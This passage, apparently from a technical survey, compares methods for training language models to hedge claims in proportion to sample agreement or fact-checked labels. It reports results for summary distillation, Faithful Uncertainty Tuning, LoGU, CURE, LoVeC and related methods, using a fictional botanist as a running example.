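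Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) argue in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that majority votes suit open-ended text poorly and risk reinforcing a model's own errors. They instead reward the model with the average log-probability that a second model assigns to its response. A model can't raise this reward just by making its samples alike, but it can still be rewarded for errors that both models share.

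### Giving each claim its own credit

Most of these methods still give one score to a whole response. It is more precise to build pairs that differ in a single claim, such as a biography of Tarvold with and without "born in 1871". The text before the deleted claim is identical in both versions, so its contribution to the DPO loss cancels exactly. The text after it is also identical, but its probabilities may change slightly because the context differs. Training then acts mainly on the birth year, and the mention of Bergen is no longer penalized for appearing in the same response.

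*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO and assigns credit to each reasoning step within a response by comparing it with the other responses in the group. The model labels each of those responses as entailing the step (+1), contradicting it (−1) or doing neither (0). The step's score is a weighted sum of these values, with more weight on responses that reached the correct final answer.

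These scores then adjust the credit that each step receives. Let $A$ be the response's advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and let $z_k$ be the score of step $k$ compared with the other steps in the same response, in standard deviations. Every token in the step receives

$$A \times \bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(A)\,\lambda z_k\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment and the method limits how far the bracket can move from 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a good response with $A = 1$ gives 1.2 to a step one standard deviation above average and 0.8 to a step one below. In a bad response with $A = -1$, the well-supported step gets −0.8 and the weak one −1.2.

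The gains over ordinary GRPO were uneven for Qwen3-4B-Base. The largest was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. Accuracy rose only from 73.4% to 74.6% on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, and from 51.1% to 52.4% on a hallucination test. It fell slightly on an easier set of mathematics problems. A different method that rewards the factuality of each step scored higher on the hallucination test, at 54.3%.

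Biographies would be harder for two reasons. First, many errors in biographies come from gaps in the model's knowledge, so other samples are less likely to contain the correct fact. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that nearly 70% of the hallucinations in their models' reasoning concerned facts that the model got right when asked separately, and other samples are likely to get such facts right. Second, a biography has no final answer to show which samples deserve more weight, so samples that repeat a false claim would count as much as those that contradict it.

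## Training a model to hedge in proportion to agreement

A model that leaves out the claims it is unsure of also leaves out many true ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates this loss with a simulation of short answers. Suppose a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. Hedging keeps these answers and marks them as uncertain.

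Simply asking a model to hedge often gives poor results. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told GPT-5-mini to hedge when it was unsure and measured how well the hedges predicted whether its answers were right. On PopQA, the hedges had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for a score based on how much sampled answers varied in meaning. (On SimpleQA, the hedges did better, with 0.81 compared with 0.73.) So a model's samples can contain information about its errors that its hedges leave out, and a developer can train the model to hedge in a way that reflects that information.

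### Summary distillation

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with confidence statements throughout. Their first stage, summary distillation, has three steps:

1. The model writes eight paragraphs in response to each of 10,000 requests, at temperature 0.7. The requests come from trivia questions, such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is."
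2. Claude 2 summarises the eight paragraphs as one, and gives each claim a confidence statement based on how many of the paragraphs contain it.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the original model to write the summary when it sees the request.

If Sunniva Tarvold trained in Copenhagen according to six of eight paragraphs and in Uppsala according to the other two, the summary might read "I'm about 75% sure that she trained in Copenhagen, though it may have been Uppsala." After training, the model should write something similar in one pass. The training text also treats each claim separately, which a preference label on a whole biography can't do.

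Claude estimates the frequencies by reading the paragraphs, without a program to split them into claims or count support. The estimates are therefore approximate, and Claude's own knowledge could bias them towards true claims. The sampling prompt contained eight example paragraphs that the researchers had checked by hand, but this stage otherwise uses no information about which claims are true.

### Rewarding text that helps a reader answer questions

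The second stage uses reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on what a reader could conclude from the paragraph. The model writes a paragraph, a simulated reader uses it to answer a related question, and the reader gives a probability to each possible answer. If $p$ is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer, the reward is

$$r = \log p.$$

Suppose the question is where Tarvold trained, and the correct answer is Uppsala. A paragraph that leaves the reader 25% sure of Uppsala gets a reward of $\log 0.25$, or about −1.39. One that leaves the reader only 1% sure gets about −4.61, so confident errors carry a heavy penalty.

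This reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its average is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. If a certain kind of claim is true 60% of the time and has one alternative, a paragraph that gives it 60% earns −0.67 on average, compared with −0.98 for 90% and −0.69 for 50%.

Paying people to read every paragraph during training would be too slow, so Band and colleagues trained two small models to imitate forecasts by Claude. One lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the other gives each answer a probability. Because the second model scores the answers separately, the probabilities might not add to 1, and a paragraph could earn a high reward by making every answer look likely. The full reward therefore subtracts $\lambda\,|1 - \sum_i p_i|$, with $\lambda = 5$. Another penalty keeps the model being trained close to its first-stage version.

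This stage needs the correct answer to each training question, so only the first stage relies on agreement alone. It also rewards only one fact per paragraph, and the model has to apply what it learns to all its other claims.

### How well the two stages worked

The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, but it was not trained to hedge. Each cell below shows accuracy followed by expected calibration error (ECE). For questions, accuracy is how often the reader's most likely answer was right. For the biographies of 500 people, it is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

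| Method | Trivia | Trivia, human readers | School and college science | Biomedicine | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality training, no hedges | 63.3% / 0.367 | 59.6% / 0.404 | 56.1% / 0.439 | 38.0% / 0.620 | 39.9% / 0.601 |
| Summary distillation | 61.0% / 0.166 | 57.4% / 0.163 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 38.5% / 0.389 | 44.5% / 0.301 |
| Both stages | 64.7% / 0.108 | 60.1% / 0.116 | 56.9% / 0.213 | 38.9% / 0.342 | 46.8% / 0.266 |
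| Eight samples summarised for each answer | 63.7% / 0.112 | – | 57.9% / 0.295 | 40.4% / 0.374 | – |

The first stage produced most of the improvement in calibration. The second improved it further everywhere, including on biographies, which neither stage had used for training. But an ECE of 0.266 still means that stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 27 percentage points on average. GPT-4 did better on biographies when simply asked to give probabilities, with an accuracy of 76.0% and an ECE of 0.210.

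The last row helps separate calibration error due to agreement from error due to training. On trivia, summarising fresh samples gave an ECE of 0.112, so the distilled model lost some calibration by answering in one pass. On science, the ECE was 0.295 even with fresh samples, so agreement was a poor guide to the chance of being right. Training on correct answers to trivia questions gave better calibration on science than agreement did.

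The unhedged model is easy to beat on ECE. The evaluation treats it as 100% confident in every claim, so its ECE equals its error rate, and any reasonable amount of hedging would lower it. As with the blanket number for Tarvold's biography in the first section, a low ECE doesn't show that the hedges fall on the right claims. Band and colleagues address this by plotting accuracy at each confidence level. The hedged paragraphs covered a wide range of confidence levels, and on trivia, accuracy stayed close to the stated confidence across that range.

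#### Higher accuracy from vaguer claims

Summary distillation never rewards a claim for being true, yet it reached 44.5% accuracy on biographies, compared with 39.9% for factuality training. Band and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to a higher proportion of claims that are less "precise" but still objective and correct.

The paper's example is a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne. The factuality-trained model gave five exact years. The model with both stages of training gave none, and marked as "certain" the claim that Byrne had a profound impact on the development of Formula One cars. A vague claim like this counts as much as an exact date and is much less likely to be wrong. Such claims probably help calibration too, because a model can mark them as certain and be right.

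So the gain in accuracy may partly reflect the kind of generalising described in the section on editing, and it doesn't mean that the model has more knowledge or uses it better. Such generalising can be worthwhile, but accuracy alone doesn't measure the lost detail. The habit also doesn't prevent confident mistakes. The same biography gave 90% confidence to a claim that Byrne had won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism.

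### Measuring whether hedges match agreement

Band and colleagues judge hedges by whether claims are true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, judge them by whether they match the model's own samples. For each assertion $a$ in a response $y$, they compare two numbers. Decisiveness, $D(a)$, is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion after seeing only the response. Confidence, $C(a)$, is the non-contradiction rate from the section on scoring. The faithfulness of the response is

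$$F(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} |D(a) - C(a)|.$$

Suppose a model writes "Tarvold was a botanist, possibly born in 1871", and readers understand "possibly" to mean 50%. All ten samples support "botanist" and two support 1871, so the gaps are 0 and 0.3, and the faithfulness is 0.85. Without "possibly", the faithfulness would be 0.6. Hedging "botanist" would also lower it, because the measure penalises unnecessary doubt as well as unjustified certainty.

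A plain average of faithfulness over many responses would favour models whose samples usually agree, since they can sound certain about everything and still score well. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts responses into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5, and one that hedges perfectly scores 1.

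A high cMFG score doesn't prove that a model hedges selectively, any more than a low ECE does. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for hedging that ignores the model's confidence, but a model that attached "possibly" to every answer would score 0.75 if readers take the word to mean 50%, because its average gap over the ten bins would be 0.25.

In the 2024 tests, five GPT and Gemini models answered short questions. None hedged without being told to, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to express uncertainty mostly made little difference, though it raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. For two of the best-scoring combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness still correlated only weakly with confidence.

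### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues use training to close this gap. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), builds its data as follows:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. A language model splits each answer into assertions.
3. An entailment model compares each assertion with the other nine answers. The score is the share of them that don't contradict it.
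4. A table turns the score into a hedge. Either another language model weaves the hedge into the sentence, or a program appends a short sentence such as "It is likely."
5. The program joins the hedged assertions into a new answer.

The model then trains on the hedged answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Eikema and colleagues based the main table on research into how people interpret such phrases, and also tried a second set:

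| Agreement score | Main hedge | Alternative hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible | highly improbable |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible | improbable |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely | doubtful |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | uncertain |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible | maybe |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely | reasonably possible |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely | good chance |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely | highly probable |
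| 0.90 to 1 | certain | definite |

Step 3 leaves out the answer being scored because an answer never contradicts itself, so including it would inflate every score. Suppose seven of ten answers to "Where did Tarvold train?" are Copenhagen, two are Lund and one is Uppsala. Each Copenhagen answer matches six of the other nine (0.67, "likely"), each Lund answer matches one (0.11, "almost impossible"), and the Uppsala answer matches none (0, "impossible"). If each answer were counted as a match for itself, Uppsala would score 0.1 even though no other answer supports it.

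All ten answers go into the training data, so the tuned model should still answer Copenhagen about 70% of the time, now with "likely" attached. FUT is meant to change only how the model presents its answers, and Eikema and colleagues found that the mix of answers changed little. The preference training in the last section, by contrast, makes majority answers more common whether or not they are true.

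#### Results on short questions

The table gives cMFG followed by accuracy for OLMo2 13B, an open model:

| Version | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 / 23.6% | 0.53 / 44.7% | 0.53 / 66.1% |
| Original, told to hedge | 0.58 / 24.9% | 0.60 / 48.0% | 0.59 / 69.2% |
| FUT, hedges woven in | 0.78 / 21.9% | 0.76 / 41.4% | 0.77 / 65.7% |
| FUT, hedges appended | 0.73 / 23.1% | 0.74 / 41.1% | 0.74 / 64.9% |

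On PopQA, FUT raised cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78. The alternative hedges reached 0.80, and a version that predicts a number instead of writing a phrase reached 0.81. Eikema and colleagues report that FUT lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three datasets.

A score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by writing "possibly" every time. The tuned model used the whole range of hedges, but a correlation between decisiveness and confidence would be better evidence of success than cMFG. The judge also interpreted the hedges using the same scale that was used to produce the training data, so readers with a different scale would find them less faithful.

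The method is weakest at low scores. More than half of the tuned model's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. A low score means that the model is guessing, but "It is impossible that Tarvold trained in Uppsala" denies a claim that is true in this example. "I don't know, but one guess is Uppsala" would describe the samples better. A developer could also combine FUT with a rule that removes claims below some score.

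#### From short answers to long ones

FUT's definitions apply to each assertion separately, so in principle the method covers biographies. But the experiments used only short answers, and Eikema and colleagues skipped the step of splitting answers into assertions when they built their data. They leave long-form text to later work.

The scoring formula would also have to change. FUT would mark an award invented in a single sample as "certain", because no other sample contradicts it. Summary distillation has the same problem, but it is harder to see because Claude decides how to treat a claim that most paragraphs omit.

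Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, come closer to handling long answers. They criticise FUT's fixed phrases as repetitive. Their method first uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to give each sentence a numerical confidence that matches the agreement among its samples. A second model then rewrites the answer with hedges suited to the audience. People preferred these hedges to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average, but the rewrite adds a model call to every answer.

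During training, the model also predicts how faithful its own confidence scores are. If the actual share of faithful sentences is $F$ and the prediction is $\hat F$, the method calculates

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2,$$

and multiplies the credit for above-average faithfulness by $1 + Z$. A perfect prediction doubles the credit. A prediction of 0.5 when the true share is 0.8 still multiplies it by 1.91, so moderate mistakes cost little. Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

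Their reward also includes terms for correct answers and for confidence that matches accuracy. Besides preserving performance, these terms probably discourage the model from making all its samples agree and calling everything certain, which could score well if the reward measured only faithfulness.

### What a hedge should report

When a model writes "probably", the word could describe how much the model's sampled answers vary or how likely the claim is to be true. Researchers disagree about which it should describe.

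In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues argue that a model's expressed confidence should reflect how much its answers vary. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which anyone can test by repeating the question. This target is also achievable in principle, because it depends only on the model and not on facts that the model may have wrong. It applies to each answer separately, while calibration is a property of a whole set of answers.

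Band and colleagues start from how readers use the text. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment after reading a model's report. If the report's probabilities are calibrated, the doctor can accurately estimate the expected loss from each option and choose the best one. How the model would answer if asked again matters to the doctor only as evidence about the diagnosis. LoGU, described in the next section, also ties hedges to truth by using fact-checked labels.

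The two targets differ when a model repeats a false claim in every sample. Suppose all ten samples now say Tarvold trained in Copenhagen, when she trained in Uppsala. Suppose also that a developer has checked many claims about where obscure scientists trained and found that 70% of those with full agreement were true. A museum wants to print the claim on a plaque. Checking an archive costs €200, and replacing a wrong plaque costs €1,000.

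| | Hedge that reports variability | Hedge that reports the chance of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "certain" (read as 99%) | "about 70% likely" |
| Faithfulness to the samples | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Average log score on such claims | −1.39 | −0.61 |
| Expected cost of a wrong plaque, as the museum sees it | €10 | €300 |
| Museum's decision | print | check the archive |

The first hedge is almost perfectly faithful but leads to the worse decision. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and arguing that only better knowledge can fix them. Eikema and colleagues likewise say that FUT doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

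The second hedge doesn't identify the error either. The museum would read that a false claim is 70% likely to be true, and the true claims in that group would get the same 70%. The accuracy of that figure also depends on the checked claims being similar to the new one. In Band and colleagues' results, expected calibration error rose from 0.108 on trivia to 0.342 on biomedical questions.

A model's own uncertainty is also hard to treat as one quantity, because different ways of measuring it can give different results. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) measured it in three ways on long reasoning texts, using token probabilities, internal activations and resampling. Across whole texts, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one based on resampling.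 The same hedges could therefore look fairly faithful by one measure and almost random by another.

Their results also show that cautious wording can appear without a matching drop in confidence. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.58 for a version trained on long reasoning examples, while confidence estimated from internal activations stayed above 0.9.

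For a biography that people will rely on, it seems better to match hedges to the chance that a claim is true than to agreement between samples, mainly because readers interpret hedges that way. Even the faithfulness measure defines decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true. Agreement is still a sensible starting point when labels are scarce. Checking a few hundred claims could then show how often a claim is true when nine samples out of ten agree on it, for the topic being written about. If a developer has no labels, it would be more honest to tell readers that the hedges describe how consistently the model answers.

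### How readers interpret hedges

Either kind of hedge works only if readers take the words as intended, and researchers don't use the same scale. Band and colleagues took their scale for judging biographies from a 1990 study, while FUT's main table draws on a 2022 review:

| Phrase | Band and colleagues | FUT |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 20–30% |
| Possible | 30% | 40–55% |
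| Likely | 75% | 55–70% |

A model trained on FUT's table would write "likely" for a score of 0.6, and a reader using the other scale would read it as 75%. That difference is larger than many of the calibration gains in this section. "Possible" is an especially poor choice because its interpretation varied more between models than that of any other expression in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a 2026 comparison of how language models interpret such words. The models ranked the phrases much as people do but gave them higher probabilities, so a language model that judges hedges may rate them as more confident than human readers would.

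Tao and colleagues collected a much larger set of human judgements. They sampled 10,000 hedged sentences from the output of four language models, and five people rated each sentence from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored the sentences using the prompt from Yona and colleagues' 2024 work, and its typical error was about 17 points. A small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points and cost almost nothing to run.

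Even that may make hedges look clearer than they are. Tao and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the 50,000 ratings, keeping only those close to the average for the intended level of confidence. This removes careless ratings, but also some real disagreement between readers.

Percentages leave readers less room to disagree about how confident a model is. Band and colleagues' fully trained model often used them, and in a small check, two people's readings of its confidence had a correlation of 0.89. For the model trained with summary distillation alone, the correlation was 0.72. Both figures come from crowd workers who had passed tests and been told to take the text literally, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

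There is less evidence here about what readers do with a hedge once they understand it. Readers in Band and colleagues' study had to ignore what they already knew, so it tested comprehension more than judgement. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which suggests that hedges in ordinary language can reduce overreliance on a model's answers. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews other studies in which hedges affected trust, agreement with the model, decisions and task performance. Badly placed hedges can therefore do harm by making readers doubt true claims or trust unhedged false ones more.

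## Training on fact-checked claim labels

The main alternative to measuring agreement is to check each claim in a set of training answers against Wikipedia or search results, then train the model to hedge, rate or drop claims like the ones that failed. If a model repeatedly answers that Sunniva Tarvold trained in Copenhagen when she trained in Uppsala, counting its samples won't reveal the error, but a reference text might. The checking happens only during training, so the finished model doesn't need to search when it answers.

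### Hedging the claims that fail

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses two failures. One is hedging too little, so that guesses look like facts. The other is hedging the wrong claims, such as a birthplace that the model would get right if asked directly. The training data come from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers a request, and GPT-4o splits the answer into claims.
2. GPT-4o checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia or a Google search.
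3. To make a good version, GPT-4o turns some of the failed claims into admissions of doubt, such as "I am not sure when Tarvold was born". This version keeps the supported claims and leaves out the remaining failed ones.
4. To make a bad version, GPT-4o does the reverse, casting doubt on supported claims and keeping the failed ones.
5. GPT-4o joins each list of claims into a fluent answer.

Supervised fine-tuning on the good versions teaches the model to hedge. DPO then teaches it where to hedge, using pairs that rank the good version above the original answer and the original above the bad version. The labels depend only on the retrieved passages, not on resampling.

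In the good versions, hedges make up at most a fifth of the claims. Mistral-7B's biographies averaged 17.7 correct and 27.9 incorrect claims, so a typical good version would contain about four hedges and leave out the other 23 or so errors. LoGU therefore trains the model to omit claims at least as much as to hedge them. Its hedges also leave out the guess, so "I am not sure when she was born" gives the reader no year to check, whereas "possibly born in 1871" would.

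The table shows results for Mistral-7B. Each cell gives factual precision, then the share of hedges that were justified. A hedge counts as justified if the model got the fact wrong when asked about it directly.

| Version | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% / – | 86.2% / – | 71.5% / – |
| Original, told to hedge | 43.6% / 76.6% | 88.5% / 29.9% | 75.4% / 48.6% |
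| Semantic entropy, hedging the least certain 10% | 41.7% / 83.1% | 88.4% / 36.3% | 73.4% / 53.1% |
| LoGU, first stage | 54.5% / 77.1% | 88.6% / 43.5% | 79.2% / 51.1% |
| LoGU, both stages | 65.4% / 80.7% | 91.3% / 54.6% | 84.4% / 61.8% |

After both stages, the average biography had 6.5 incorrect claims instead of 27.9, but it also had fewer correct claims (12.3 instead of 17.7). It also contained 6.3 hedges.

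The third row directly compares LoGU with semantic entropy, a sampling method. Semantic entropy chose slightly better claims to hedge on biographies, while LoGU chose better ones on the other two datasets. The difference in precision is less useful for comparing the two methods, because hedging only a tenth of the claims can't raise precision much when 61% of them are false.

In a human evaluation, answers from a model trained with 20% hedges were the most helpful. Training with 60% hedges made the answers noticeably less helpful and fluent.

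#### Short answers and long ones

LoGU's prompts let the model choose which facts to include, so it can raise its precision by avoiding difficult ones. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from much of the same team, instead specifies which facts to cover, such as a film's director and release date, in each of its roughly 4,000 long-form questions. Each fact also has its own short question, with the correct answer taken from Wikidata.

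The benchmark counts a fact as unknown to a model if five sampled answers to the short question are all wrong. It compares the samples with the correct answer rather than with each other, so a fact counts as unknown even if the five wrong answers are identical.

Yang and colleagues instructed ten models to express uncertainty, and none hedged more than 6% of the facts outside its knowledge. Eight hedged such facts less often in long answers than in short ones, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the opposite. Llama-3-8B hedged 7.5% of the facts only in the short answer and 0.6% only in the long one. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 14.3% and 0.6%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the refusals of newer ones.

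They then trained Llama-3-8B on short answers, on long answers with a LoGU-style method, or on both:

| Training | Long answers: unknown facts hedged | Long answers: known facts correct | Short answers: unknown facts hedged | Short answers: known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 38.6% | 79.5% |
| Long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
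| Both | 34.2% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 79.4% |

Training on long answers led to much more hedging in short answers, but training on short answers carried over poorly to long ones. Methods such as FUT, whose training data contain only short answers, may therefore work less well on long answers.

The losses on known facts nearly cancel the gains on unknown ones. In long answers, the share of facts that Llama handled correctly, by stating a known fact or hedging an unknown one, rose only from 50.7% to 51.1% with long-answer training and to 53.6% with both kinds of training. The precision of its unhedged statements fell from 58.0% to 51.5% with long-answer training, while Mistral's barely changed. LoGU's large gains on ordinary biographies may therefore depend on the model being free to leave out difficult facts.

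### Attaching a confidence to each claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, which trains a model to reason about a request and then list its claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. These scores can express more degrees of doubt than "I am not sure". A final prompt turns the claims above a chosen confidence threshold into prose.

CURE has three stages:

1. **Format.** Llama-3.1-8B writes example answers, and VeriScore checks their claims against retrieved evidence. A larger Llama model then corrects the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 where the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 for unsupported claims. After fine-tuning on these examples, reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
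2. **Confidence.** The larger model corrects the confidences in new answers in the same way, along with the reasoning about them, but leaves the claims unchanged. DPO marks the corrected version as better. Because both versions contain the same claims, the pair mainly teaches the model about confidence.
3. **Factuality.** Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards true claims, minus a fixed cost for every claim, true or false. The reward applies only to the tokens that state the claims. It skips the confidence tokens and the reasoning about confidence, so that this stage doesn't undo the previous one.

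VeriScore's checks supply the truth labels. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt but doesn't count how many of them support a claim.

#### Why one combined reward fails

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding truth and calibration together by adding a term based on the Brier score to the GRPO reward. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9, which they attribute to two causes.

True claims become more common as training goes on, so a model can score well by giving every claim high confidence. If nine in ten claims are true, a model that gives each one 0.9 earns an average of 0.91 on the calibration term. A model that can identify every error earns 1, so learning to find the false claims adds at most 0.09.

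Second, GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims. An answer usually gets a higher reward because more of its claims are true, which hides the smaller effect of better confidences. Giving more weight to the rarer false claims didn't fix this. On FactBench, a set of prompts based on real user requests, the best combined reward reached an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.667 for the three separate stages. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.9% and 84.4%.

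#### CURE's results on biographies

| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| After fine-tuning on the format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| After reinforcement learning on the format | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| After confidence training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| After factuality training | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

CURE made the biographies much more accurate, but calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The base model's confidences come from its token probabilities, and Liu and Wang attribute its lower calibration error to uniformly low confidence on claims that are often wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base model also ranked its claims slightly better, which uniform scores couldn't do. Perhaps CURE stopped the model from making its most obvious guesses, leaving errors that are harder to spot. CURE did improve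 AUROC on FactBench, from 0.541 to 0.667, and on LongFact, from 0.591 to 0.669.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from confidence training, even though its preference pairs don't rank one claim above another. Training the model to write doubts into its reasoning may change which claims it then makes.

#### Rating sentences as the model writes

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the separate list of claims. Its models add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. For the DPO version, GPT-4o reads the evidence and scores how factual each sentence is. The preferred answer carries these scores, and the rejected one has the same sentences with random wrong scores. For the GRPO version, a copy of the model being trained reads the evidence and does the scoring. If $f$ is the score from the evidence and $c$ is the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward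 for a sentence increases with

$$f \log c + (1-f)\log(1-c).$$

For a completely false sentence, a confidence of 0.9 earns a reward of −2.30, and a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.36. The reward doesn't penalise the false sentence itself, so the model learns to give its errors low confidence rather than remove them. As before, the labels don't use resampling.

Zhang and colleagues compared these ratings with two sampling methods: a SelfCheckGPT-style score and LUQ, which also checks each sentence against further samples. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on biographies, with LoVeC's models rating a fixed text. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the confidences rank the sentences by factuality. The calibration error is a version of ECE for graded labels.

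| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-style score | 0.203 | 0.265 | 0.588 |
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on the checked scores | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.560 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.656 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.647 |

LoVeC's confidences are far better calibrated than LUQ's but rank the sentences only slightly better. So the labels mostly taught the model what scale to use. A developer could probably get part of the same benefit by using a set of checked claims to adjust agreement scores, an option the table doesn't include.

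LoVeC is also about 20 times faster than LUQ at generating answers. Combining the two raised rank correlation by about 0.05 on average, so each carries some information the other lacks. When the model labelled its own DPO data instead of relying on GPT-4o as the checker, the results were only slightly worse and still better than LUQ's.

### Keeping the claims that pass

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to decide what goes into the final answer. Its method, Calibration-Aware Generation, is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. VeriScore splits each reasoning step into claims and checks them with a web search. A step gets the label "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims passes, and "unreliable" if not.

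GPT-5 then rewrites the original answer, removing or weakening anything that came from an unreliable step. On 1,000 examples, this raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added no new information. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples teaches the model to label its own steps and answer from the reliable ones. Smaller models then go through a second stage, learning to match a larger trained model's token probabilities on their own answers. The method doesn't produce its labels by resampling.

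Luo and colleagues report an F1 score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training | Biographies | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 67.5 |
| Learning to decline | 32.2 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward | 47.7 | 69.2 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 54.7 | 73.1 |

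The method did better than reinforcement learning with the same fact-checker, perhaps because it labels each step instead of scoring the whole answer. The labels also affect what the model writes, since answers grew longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the opposite.

Final answers from the three Qwen3 models were 56% to 63% shorter than before. The F1 score gives no credit for true claims beyond the target, so it may not reflect all the detail readers lose.

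#### Rewarding facts the model could have included

Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, also penalises an answer for what it leaves out. It's the only one of these methods that uses resampling to prepare its labels:

1. The base model answers each training question eight times, and a program pools the claims.
2. A checker compares each claim with ten documents from Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
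3. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of facts that the model is able to state.
4. The supported and refuted claims are used to train a small truthfulness model, which later scores claims without searching.

GRPO then rewards answers that cover the checklist without contradicting it and that the truthfulness model rates highly. The eight samples serve only to find claims, and agreement between them has no effect on the label, so a true fact that appears once can enter the checklist just like one that appears eight times.

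For Qwen2.5-14B, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, recall rose from 61.4% to 77.6% and precision from 68.5% to 70.4%. Using FActScore as the reward raised it only to 54.8%. That reward also lowered recall from 66.1% to 53.2% on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles. The full method raised LongWiki recall to 68.1%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the truthfulness model alone, FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on LongWiki fell to 36.9%. With the checklist alone, recall stayed high, but FActScore reached only 48.8%.

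### What outside evidence adds

A fact-checker can mark Copenhagen as false even if every sample repeats it. This is the clearest advantage of fact-checked labels over agreement, and it may partly explain why FactTune-FS outperformed FactTune-MC. But the label corrects only the answer about Tarvold. The trained model has no reference text when it writes about another botanist, so it can avoid a repeated error only if its internal state distinguishes the error from real knowledge.

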